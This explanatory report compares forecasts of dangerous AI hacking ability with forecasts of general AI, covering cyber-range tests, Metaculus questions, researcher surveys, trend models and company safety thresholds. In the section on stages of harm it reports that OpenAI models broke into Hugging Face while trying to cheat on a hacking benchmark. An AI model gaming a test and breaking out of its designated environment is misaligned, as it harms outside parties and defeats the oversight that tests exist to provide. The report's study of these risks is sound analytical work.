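# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities and Forecasting General AI

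## What separates a forecast of a dangerous capability from a forecast of general AI?

AI forecasting assigns dates and probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence. Some forecasts concern a dangerous capability, which is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or the system acted on it unprompted. One example is breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Other forecasts concern general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions of general AI differ, so each forecast has to include its own. Both kinds of forecast usually take the form of a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date of a stated event. People often report only the median date.

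### Two questions taken apart

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network in which testers can safely run attacks from start to finish. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its builders deliberately planted no route to the goal. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

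A question about general AI looks quite different. Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of its members, and since 2020 it has asked them for the date of a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person. The original wording stands in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Both forecasts have the same parts:

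| Part | AISI on Zero Energy | Metaculus on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model gains administrative control of the research part of the network | One software system passes four tests of conversation, common sense, mathematics and game play |
| Date or probability | A plain "no" for models released in 2026 | A probability distribution over dates up to 2200 |
| Conditions | No human help, no hints, the model's safeguards switched off | One unified system; limits on exam papers in the training data and on hours of play |
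| Resolution criteria | The model hands over the correct password hash of one administrator account | A demonstration, or a credible statement by the developers; a vote of three people settles disputes |

(A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, which an attacker can often use in place of the password itself.)

Resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether a forecast event has happened, and small changes in them can move a forecast by years. The Metaculus question requires an AI system to converse by text well enough to win an old chatbot prize, score 90% on a test of common-sense reading, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. These criteria set a modest standard for general intelligence, and Metaculus later renamed the question "weakly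 general AI". In July 2025 its median was May 2027. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a companion question, sets stricter criteria. Its median in October 2025 was June 2033, about six years later, mostly because of the different definition.

Hacking questions have the same weakness on a smaller scale. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The prediction had failed by its written test, but it is less clear whether the models had done what the prediction was about. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of the result, including a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. They recovered the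 right hash, but started with more access than AISI had intended.

The word "hardened", meaning fitted with strong defences, causes similar trouble. AISI applies it to Zero Energy, while OpenAI's definition of a critical hacking ability refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's skills "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". So a question about a hardened simulated network would have resolved yes by December 2026, but on Irregular's evidence, a question about fully hardened targets would not have.

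### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in how it is set up. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and tests can measure them separately. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark, ExploitBench, that gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists.

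Testers measure these skills with exercises that vary widely in size. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the contestant breaks into a small purpose-built program or server and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag. A cyber range requires a whole sequence of attack steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical processes such as pumps, valves and switchgear.

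Real networks may also have a security operations team that watches for suspicious activity and responds to it. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no such team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the result offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

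### Why a system can be dangerous and still not general

AI improves at different rates in different fields, so a forecast of general AI can't double as a forecast of a dangerous capability. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* describes progress so far as jagged, with models ahead of people in some areas and far behind in others. It argues that the first risks to society at large should therefore come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Its clearest example is biology, where a malicious expert would need a model with strong biological skills, whether or not it could also run an office.

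For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but came last among the compared models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models could use tools. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports both results. It also gives a reason for caution, because the model's score fell to 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

The unevenness also appears within hacking. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It barely improved at evading detection, scoring 52% against Sol's 51%, and evasion matters a good deal if the target has a security operations team.

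Training is probably part of the explanation. Developers improve models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the result. A computer can test whether an exploit gives control of a machine, but it may take months to learn whether a business plan or laboratory procedure works, and people may still disagree afterwards.

This argument weakens as a harmful task demands longer and more flexible problem-solving, because the date when AI can do the task should then be closer to the date of general AI. Solving Zero Energy, for example, required protocol analysis and knowledge of operating systems and cryptography. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, over a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. This looks more like research than a narrow trick. Disagreements about the gap between the two dates are often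 disagreements about what the harmful task requires.

### Five stages between capability and harm

A statement such as "AI will be able to hack power grids by 2028" could refer to any of five events: the capability exists in a laboratory, someone demonstrates it in a test, attackers gain access to it, attackers use it, or the attack causes harm. These events can happen far apart in time.

Outsiders can't easily observe the first stage. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. The attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public learned what an unreleased model could do because a test went wrong, but it normally has to rely on the developer to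 announce such capabilities. Some forecast questions explicitly depend on the developer's report. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its systems at medium cybersecurity risk or higher by the end of 2025, and it resolved as yes based on the company's rating.

The demonstration can come months later. By 10 August 2026, OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). AISI published the Zero Energy result in December. Even then, a test shows only the minimum the models can do, since they might have done more with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide.

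Access depends on decisions as much as on technology. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol and put safeguards on Astra. It says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own tests, and an attacker can try more than once. Safeguards also stop limiting access once an open-weight model catches up, because anyone can download and run such a model and its developer cannot withdraw it. Epoch AI, drawing on estimates by AISI and Irregular, placed the hacking ability of the open-weight GLM 5.2 between those of two Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI doubts that this lag will hold for the strongest models, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol jumped well above the earlier trend in hacking ability.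 Forecasters can also ask about access alone, as in *Stephen Casper*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, which had a probability of 90% that a system with hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos would be widely available by the end of 2026.

The AI that attackers use may be much less capable than the best model in a laboratory. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no powers that ordinary attackers lack. Only the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. The rise therefore should not be taken as the date when attackers began to use abilities like those in the Zero Energy test.

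The stages also need not come in order. At Hugging Face, the models acted on their own, so use came before any attacker had access. In July 2025, the 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) gave a median date of July 2028 for an AI getting into systems outside its designated environment, and a 25% chance that this would happen before the end of January 2027. The Hugging Face break-in, which at least fits the question's title, happened in July 2026.

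Harm is the last stage and has the most demanding criteria. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) could resolve yes only if an attack before 1 July 2026 made substantial use of AI, was attributed to a state actor by a credible body, and disrupted critical infrastructure, such as power, water or health care, in a G20 country. Espionage without disruption did not count, nor did blocked attacks or outages caused solely by defenders shutting systems down. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and no such event occurred.

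An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions later that year shows how much these conditions exclude. *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’* (Martin, 2026) reported that the department said on 27 November it had taken some online services offline as a precaution. Three days later the Prime Minister described the attack as AI-enabled. That description might have satisfied the first RAND condition, which accepts credible reports that use the term "AI-enabled". But nobody had publicly named a culprit, and the conditions exclude precautionary shutdowns. *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) points out that it was also unknown whether AI had helped human attackers or had run the intrusion itself. If the deadline had fallen in December, the question would probably still have resolved no, even though people could not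 reach their benefits service.

Different criteria can also make two reasonable forecasts seem contradictory. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack (one that locks up data for payment) on UK critical infrastructure by 2028. The RAND forecast of 4% covered about six months and included only disruption caused by state actors.

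### Medians, tails and conditional forecasts

The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening, but it doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. In the July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the community gave a 25% chance by late December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. The second quarter of the probability covers 16 months and the third covers three years. The community also left 1.5% for dates after 2200. For someone who has to prepare defences, the early dates may matter more than the median, because a one-in-four chance of needing the defences that soon is hard to ignore.

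A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else is true, and readers easily drop the assumption. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% for such an event by 2050. If it does happen, the experts gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Taking the condition to mean an event by 2050, the plain probability for 2035 is roughly

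0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

or 31%. (The result is approximate, because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians.) A headline reading "experts see a 50% chance of an AI disaster by 2035" would overstate the forecast by 19 percentage points.

A forecast of one kind of harm can also be conditional on a scenario for AI as a whole, so a forecast of general progress can inform it. The same experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Many of them named deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, as a main driver of future losses, so the difference between the two figures is at best a rough guide to how AI progress would affect break-ins on hardened networks.

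## How are forecasts of general AI made, and what do they say?

Forecasters use four main methods to predict when general AI will arrive: surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms, standing panels of experts, and models that extrapolate measured trends. The newest results range from 2027 to 2098, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because the forecasts define general AI differently.

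### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016 about when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible. It defines HLMI as AI that can, without help, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible by each of several given years, while others name the year by which it will reach each of several given probabilities. Each respondent's answers are points on a curve of probability against date, and AI Impacts combines the curves into one.

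AI Impacts collected the answers to its newest survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

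The largest shift, 12 years, came between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds, but AI Impacts also expanded its pool of respondents from two publication venues to six, according to its *FAQ* on methods. The wider sample may have contributed to the shift, although the 2024 round also used six venues and the date still moved five years earlier.

A bigger problem is that the answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. The gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition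 and wording may contribute. The gap has narrowed from about 105 years in the 2022 survey and 69 in the 2023 survey.

The sample has weaknesses too. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who know the most about unreleased models, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. According to the review, a more important limitation is that experts have no track record of predicting general AI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are.

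Under an easier definition, some researchers think general AI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is too small to give a reliable date. Much of the difference from AI Impacts' result probably comes from the definition, since it would be odd to claim that AI already does every task better and more cheaply than people.

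### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, each member enters a probability distribution over dates and can revise it at any time. In July 2026 the community's median was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Written resolution criteria make these forecasts easier to check than survey answers, but they make the dates depend on a few specific tests.

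The four tests for weakly general AI are less straightforward than they look. Metaculus requires a conversation good enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell people from programs by exchanging text messages with them. Nobody has held the contest for several years, so someone would have to stage an equivalent. In the common-sense test, the system must work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy.

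The mathematics test limits the system to fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which very probably contain more than that, so a model could answer every question correctly and still fail to qualify. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to make many correct moves before earning any reward, and the limit of 100 hours excludes systems that need years of practice. One system has to pass all four tests, so Metaculus excludes a bundle of "sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

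One objection to using this question in safety work is that a system could meet every criterion without being dangerous. This is correct for hacking, because none of the tests involves finding a vulnerability, building an exploit or moving through a network. A program that passes for a person could help with fraud, and an intruder needs some of the persistence that the Atari game demands, but passing either test wouldn't show whether the system could break into a well-defended network.

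A system can also be dangerous without meeting the criteria. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the question was still open and the median forecast for its resolution was two years away, so anyone waiting for it to resolve would have had no warning. The forecast could still be a rough gauge of general progress, but the limit on exam papers makes it less useful even for that, because the question may stay open for reasons that have little to do with ability.

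The companion question on the first general AI system is more demanding. Metaculus requires the system to pass a two-hour conversation test that allows text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also do well on a broad set of academic questions and on programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car. Programming is much closer to hacking than anything in the easier question. Controlling a robot has no bearing on hacking, but that requirement could delay the date when a system qualifies by years.

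### Why the Metaculus medians moved later

Both medians were later in July 2026 than in early 2025, although AI improved quickly in between:

| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | October 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
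| April 2026 | April 2028 | |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The main reason for the first column is simple arithmetic. At the end of August 2025, the Metaculus community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. January 2026 then passed and the question stayed open, which ruled out the earliest quarter of the distribution. The new median has to split the remaining 75% in half, so it falls where the old distribution reached

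0.25 + 0.75 / 2 = 0.625

or 62.5%. If the probability between April 2027 and June 2030 is spread evenly, that point is in November 2028. If more of it lies near the start of the period, the point is a few months earlier. So a forecaster who learned nothing except that the event hadn't happened would have moved the median by well over a year.

In April 2026 the actual Metaculus median was 11 April 2028, and in July it was 23 August 2028. The passing of time alone can therefore explain the whole delay, and the community may even have come to expect slightly faster progress. Similarly, in December 2024 the community put a 25% chance on dates before September 2025, and the median moved later as those dates passed.

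Rising abilities don't prevent this, because forecasters already expected them to rise. A median moves earlier only when progress relevant to the resolution criteria beats expectations by enough to make up for the time that has passed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an assessment of skills relevant to AI research in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that those skills are increasingly hard to measure. Such skills can improve without anyone training a model on fewer than ten SAT papers, as the resolution criteria require.

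*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a median can also move because different people are forecasting. That probably matters little for weakly general AI, where the number of forecasters rose only from 1,581 to about 1,700. It could matter more for the companion question. On Metaculus, that question went from 1,499 forecasters and a median of April 2030 in February 2025 to about 1,800 forecasters and a median of September 2032 by March 2026. The passage of time without such an AI probably explains only part of that move, because forecasters had given just a 25% chance that it would arrive before October 2026.

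### Standing panels of experts

Surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records from earlier tournaments.

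Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when general AI would arrive. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. General AI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

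The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so the plain probability of general AI by 2050 is roughly 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%, and by 2039 it is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20%. To find the unconditional median, one has to find the date by which the conditional probability reaches

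0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

That lies halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so in about 2057 or 2058.

The panel's opinion settles the question, even though the definition is detailed. Experts could disagree about whether a system had met the 90% mark in every occupation, and some might resist the label for reasons outside the definition. A footnote in the institute's post also describes the event differently, as AI outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so any panelists who had the footnote's version in mind would give later dates.

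Asking the same people again shows how their views change. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technologies where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. It repeated the question in the spring of 2026. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest, but a different mix of respondents can't have caused them.

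The panel may be revising its forecasts too slowly. Its median expert expected models to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, meaning they would complete 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Models that extrapolate trends

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group forecasts several milestones, starting with the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when a company developing general AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone is narrower than general AI, but the group treats it as a step toward it.

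The AI Futures Project's model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software efficiency. Increasing effective compute makes AI better at coding, better AI speeds up research, and faster research increases effective compute further. To get a date from this loop, the group has to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. In August 2026 it described three ways to do this, one based on time horizons, one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and one on the leading company's revenue.

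The group prefers the method based on the speed-up, and a simple version of it needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that AI currently makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected this gain to double every five months, and he put the speed-up at the automated-coder stage at 20 times, a gain of 19. The time remaining is then

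5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives about May 2028. The result depends strongly on the inputs. If the starting speed-up is 1.2 times, the gain is only 0.2 and the calculation gives about 33 months, or May 2029. With the original starting speed-up and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it gives 15 months, or November 2027.

The evidence for those inputs is limited. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this range is too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026, but the group suspects staff overestimate the benefit. Kokotajlo chose a value between these results.

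The other two methods have different weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and possibly no finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the time-horizon trend should accelerate. The revenue method assumes that revenue will keep growing tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, so that pattern may not continue.

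All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method. The group acknowledges that an unconscious bias towards its existing views may have influenced those choices, and says that one author, Eli Lifland, had seen results from the simple model before setting his values for the speed-up method.

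The forecasters then adjust the model's output using their own judgement. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

Changes to a forecasting model can move its dates by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. A few months later, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

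The newest update, from 10 November 2026, followed a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR also guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that stage, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

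These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause agreed by companies or imposed by governments would delay the milestones without proving the forecasters wrong. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. METR's report influenced the update more than any other single factor, so the new dates are sensitive to one uncertain estimate about one company.

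Others who follow the field closely read the evidence differently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people are only now catching up with evidence that was available months earlier.

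### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

The events and the ways of settling them differ widely:

| Forecast | Event | How it resolves | Newest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | No formal test | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Any occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | No formal test | 50% by 2098 |
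| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | Demonstration or credible developer statement | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Harder conversation test, academic questions, programming, robotics | Demonstration or credible developer statement | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work, within a cost limit | Majority of the panel agrees | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
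| AI Futures Project, automated coder | A company would sooner lose its engineers than its coding AI | No formal test | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead) |
| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert-dominating AI | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No formal test | 35–65% before 2028 |

Comparing forecasts by similar people about different events shows the effect of definitions. In AI Impacts' survey, replacing HLMI with full automation of labour moves the forecast 56 years later. On Metaculus, the stricter criteria add about four years. Forecasts can also use the same term for different events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI, 12 years earlier than AI Impacts' date, but it defines HLMI as AI that beats people at every cognitive task, with no mention of physical work or cost. Its respondents were also a different group,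 so the whole gap can't be attributed to the definition.

Different beliefs can lead forecasters to very different forecasts of similar events. The panel's general AI and the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI both cover non-physical work across all fields, but the second requires more skill because it has to match top experts. The panel adds requirements for cost and commercial availability, which could delay its date a little. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the more skilled system a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median expert gives the less skilled one about a 20% chance by 2039. The definitions can't plausibly explain why the more skilled system gets a much higher probability by an earlier date.

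Some of the gap comes from timing and assumptions. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and its forecast allows for regulation and deliberate slowdowns. But most of the gap probably comes from disagreement about whether automating AI research will greatly accelerate progress. If it will, an automated coder could lead to general AI within a year or two, and the choice among the AI Futures Project's milestones hardly affects the forecast date. If progress instead depends on slow experiments, scarce data or the spread of AI through the economy, those milestones could be decades apart.

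Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, across all questions, to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

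## How are thresholds for dangerous hacking ability defined?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that should trigger safeguards or some other action when a model reaches it. Forecasters of dangerous hacking ability can predict when models will cross these existing thresholds rather than define their own. AI companies have written most of them in published safety frameworks, and each company judges whether its own models have crossed them. Governments have begun to set their own thresholds or to require companies to have them.

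### From a threat scenario to an action

To define a threshold, a company needs a threat scenario, an ability that would make the scenario feasible, evidence that a model has the ability, and an action to take if it does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all four.

OpenAI starts from severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then looks for a plausible way that AI could cause such harm. People with only existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example) must be unable to cause the same outcome, and the outcome must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability involved.

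For hacking, this produces two levels. The scenario behind the "High" level is a large increase in familiar kinds of attack. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit such attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The scenario behind the "Critical" level is a catastrophe caused by a single actor who hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

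- It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise a novel attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. It can then order a closer investigation by expert attackers or outside evaluators. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, so testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. An internal group of company leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's top leadership, which decides.

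Automated tests are better at ruling an ability out than at confirming it. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document it wrote to comply with AI laws. For example, a model that can't exploit known flaws is unlikely to succeed with unknown ones, but one that exploits known flaws easily may still be poor at finding new ones. A low score is reassuring only if the testers did a good job of drawing out the model's abilities.

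At the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong security and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. It must also have safeguards against the model acting on its own before it uses the model widely inside the company. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

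OpenAI uses forecasts to decide when to start work on safeguards. It starts when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that this was because scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High.

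### How the companies' thresholds differ

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' wording as of January 2026. The table uses the paper's text for every company except OpenAI. "Consequence" means the harm the company wants to prevent.

| Threshold | Attacker assumed | Target | Degree of autonomy | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
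| OpenAI, High | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or software with vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Automates whole operations, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| OpenAI, Critical | A single actor | Many hardened critical systems, or any hardened target | No human intervention, or only a high-level goal | Catastrophe through military or industrial systems, or through OpenAI's own |
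| Anthropic, 2025 wording, since replaced | Not stated | Not stated | "Enhance or automate" | Sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Highly skilled, as Jackson and colleagues classify it | Not stated | Assistance is enough | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon, Critical | Moderately skilled, with undergraduate-level knowledge | Software with new, high-value vulnerabilities | Helps to find flaws, automates exploiting them | Not stated |
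| Meta, Cyber 1 | Highly skilled, as Jackson and colleagues classify it | A fully patched company network with best-practice security | Complete | Ransom, or theft of a company's most valuable secrets |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | As above | Popular software with best-practice security | Complete | Exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not stated | Individuals and companies | Runs entire scams | Widespread economic damage |

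Anthropic's row is out of date because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic put its tiers for hacking in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. Jackson and colleagues note that those tiers depend on an attack's novelty and persistence as well as how far AI automates it.

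The rewrite also weakened the link between threshold and action. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but a forecast that it will cross one of its thresholds no longer implies that it will.

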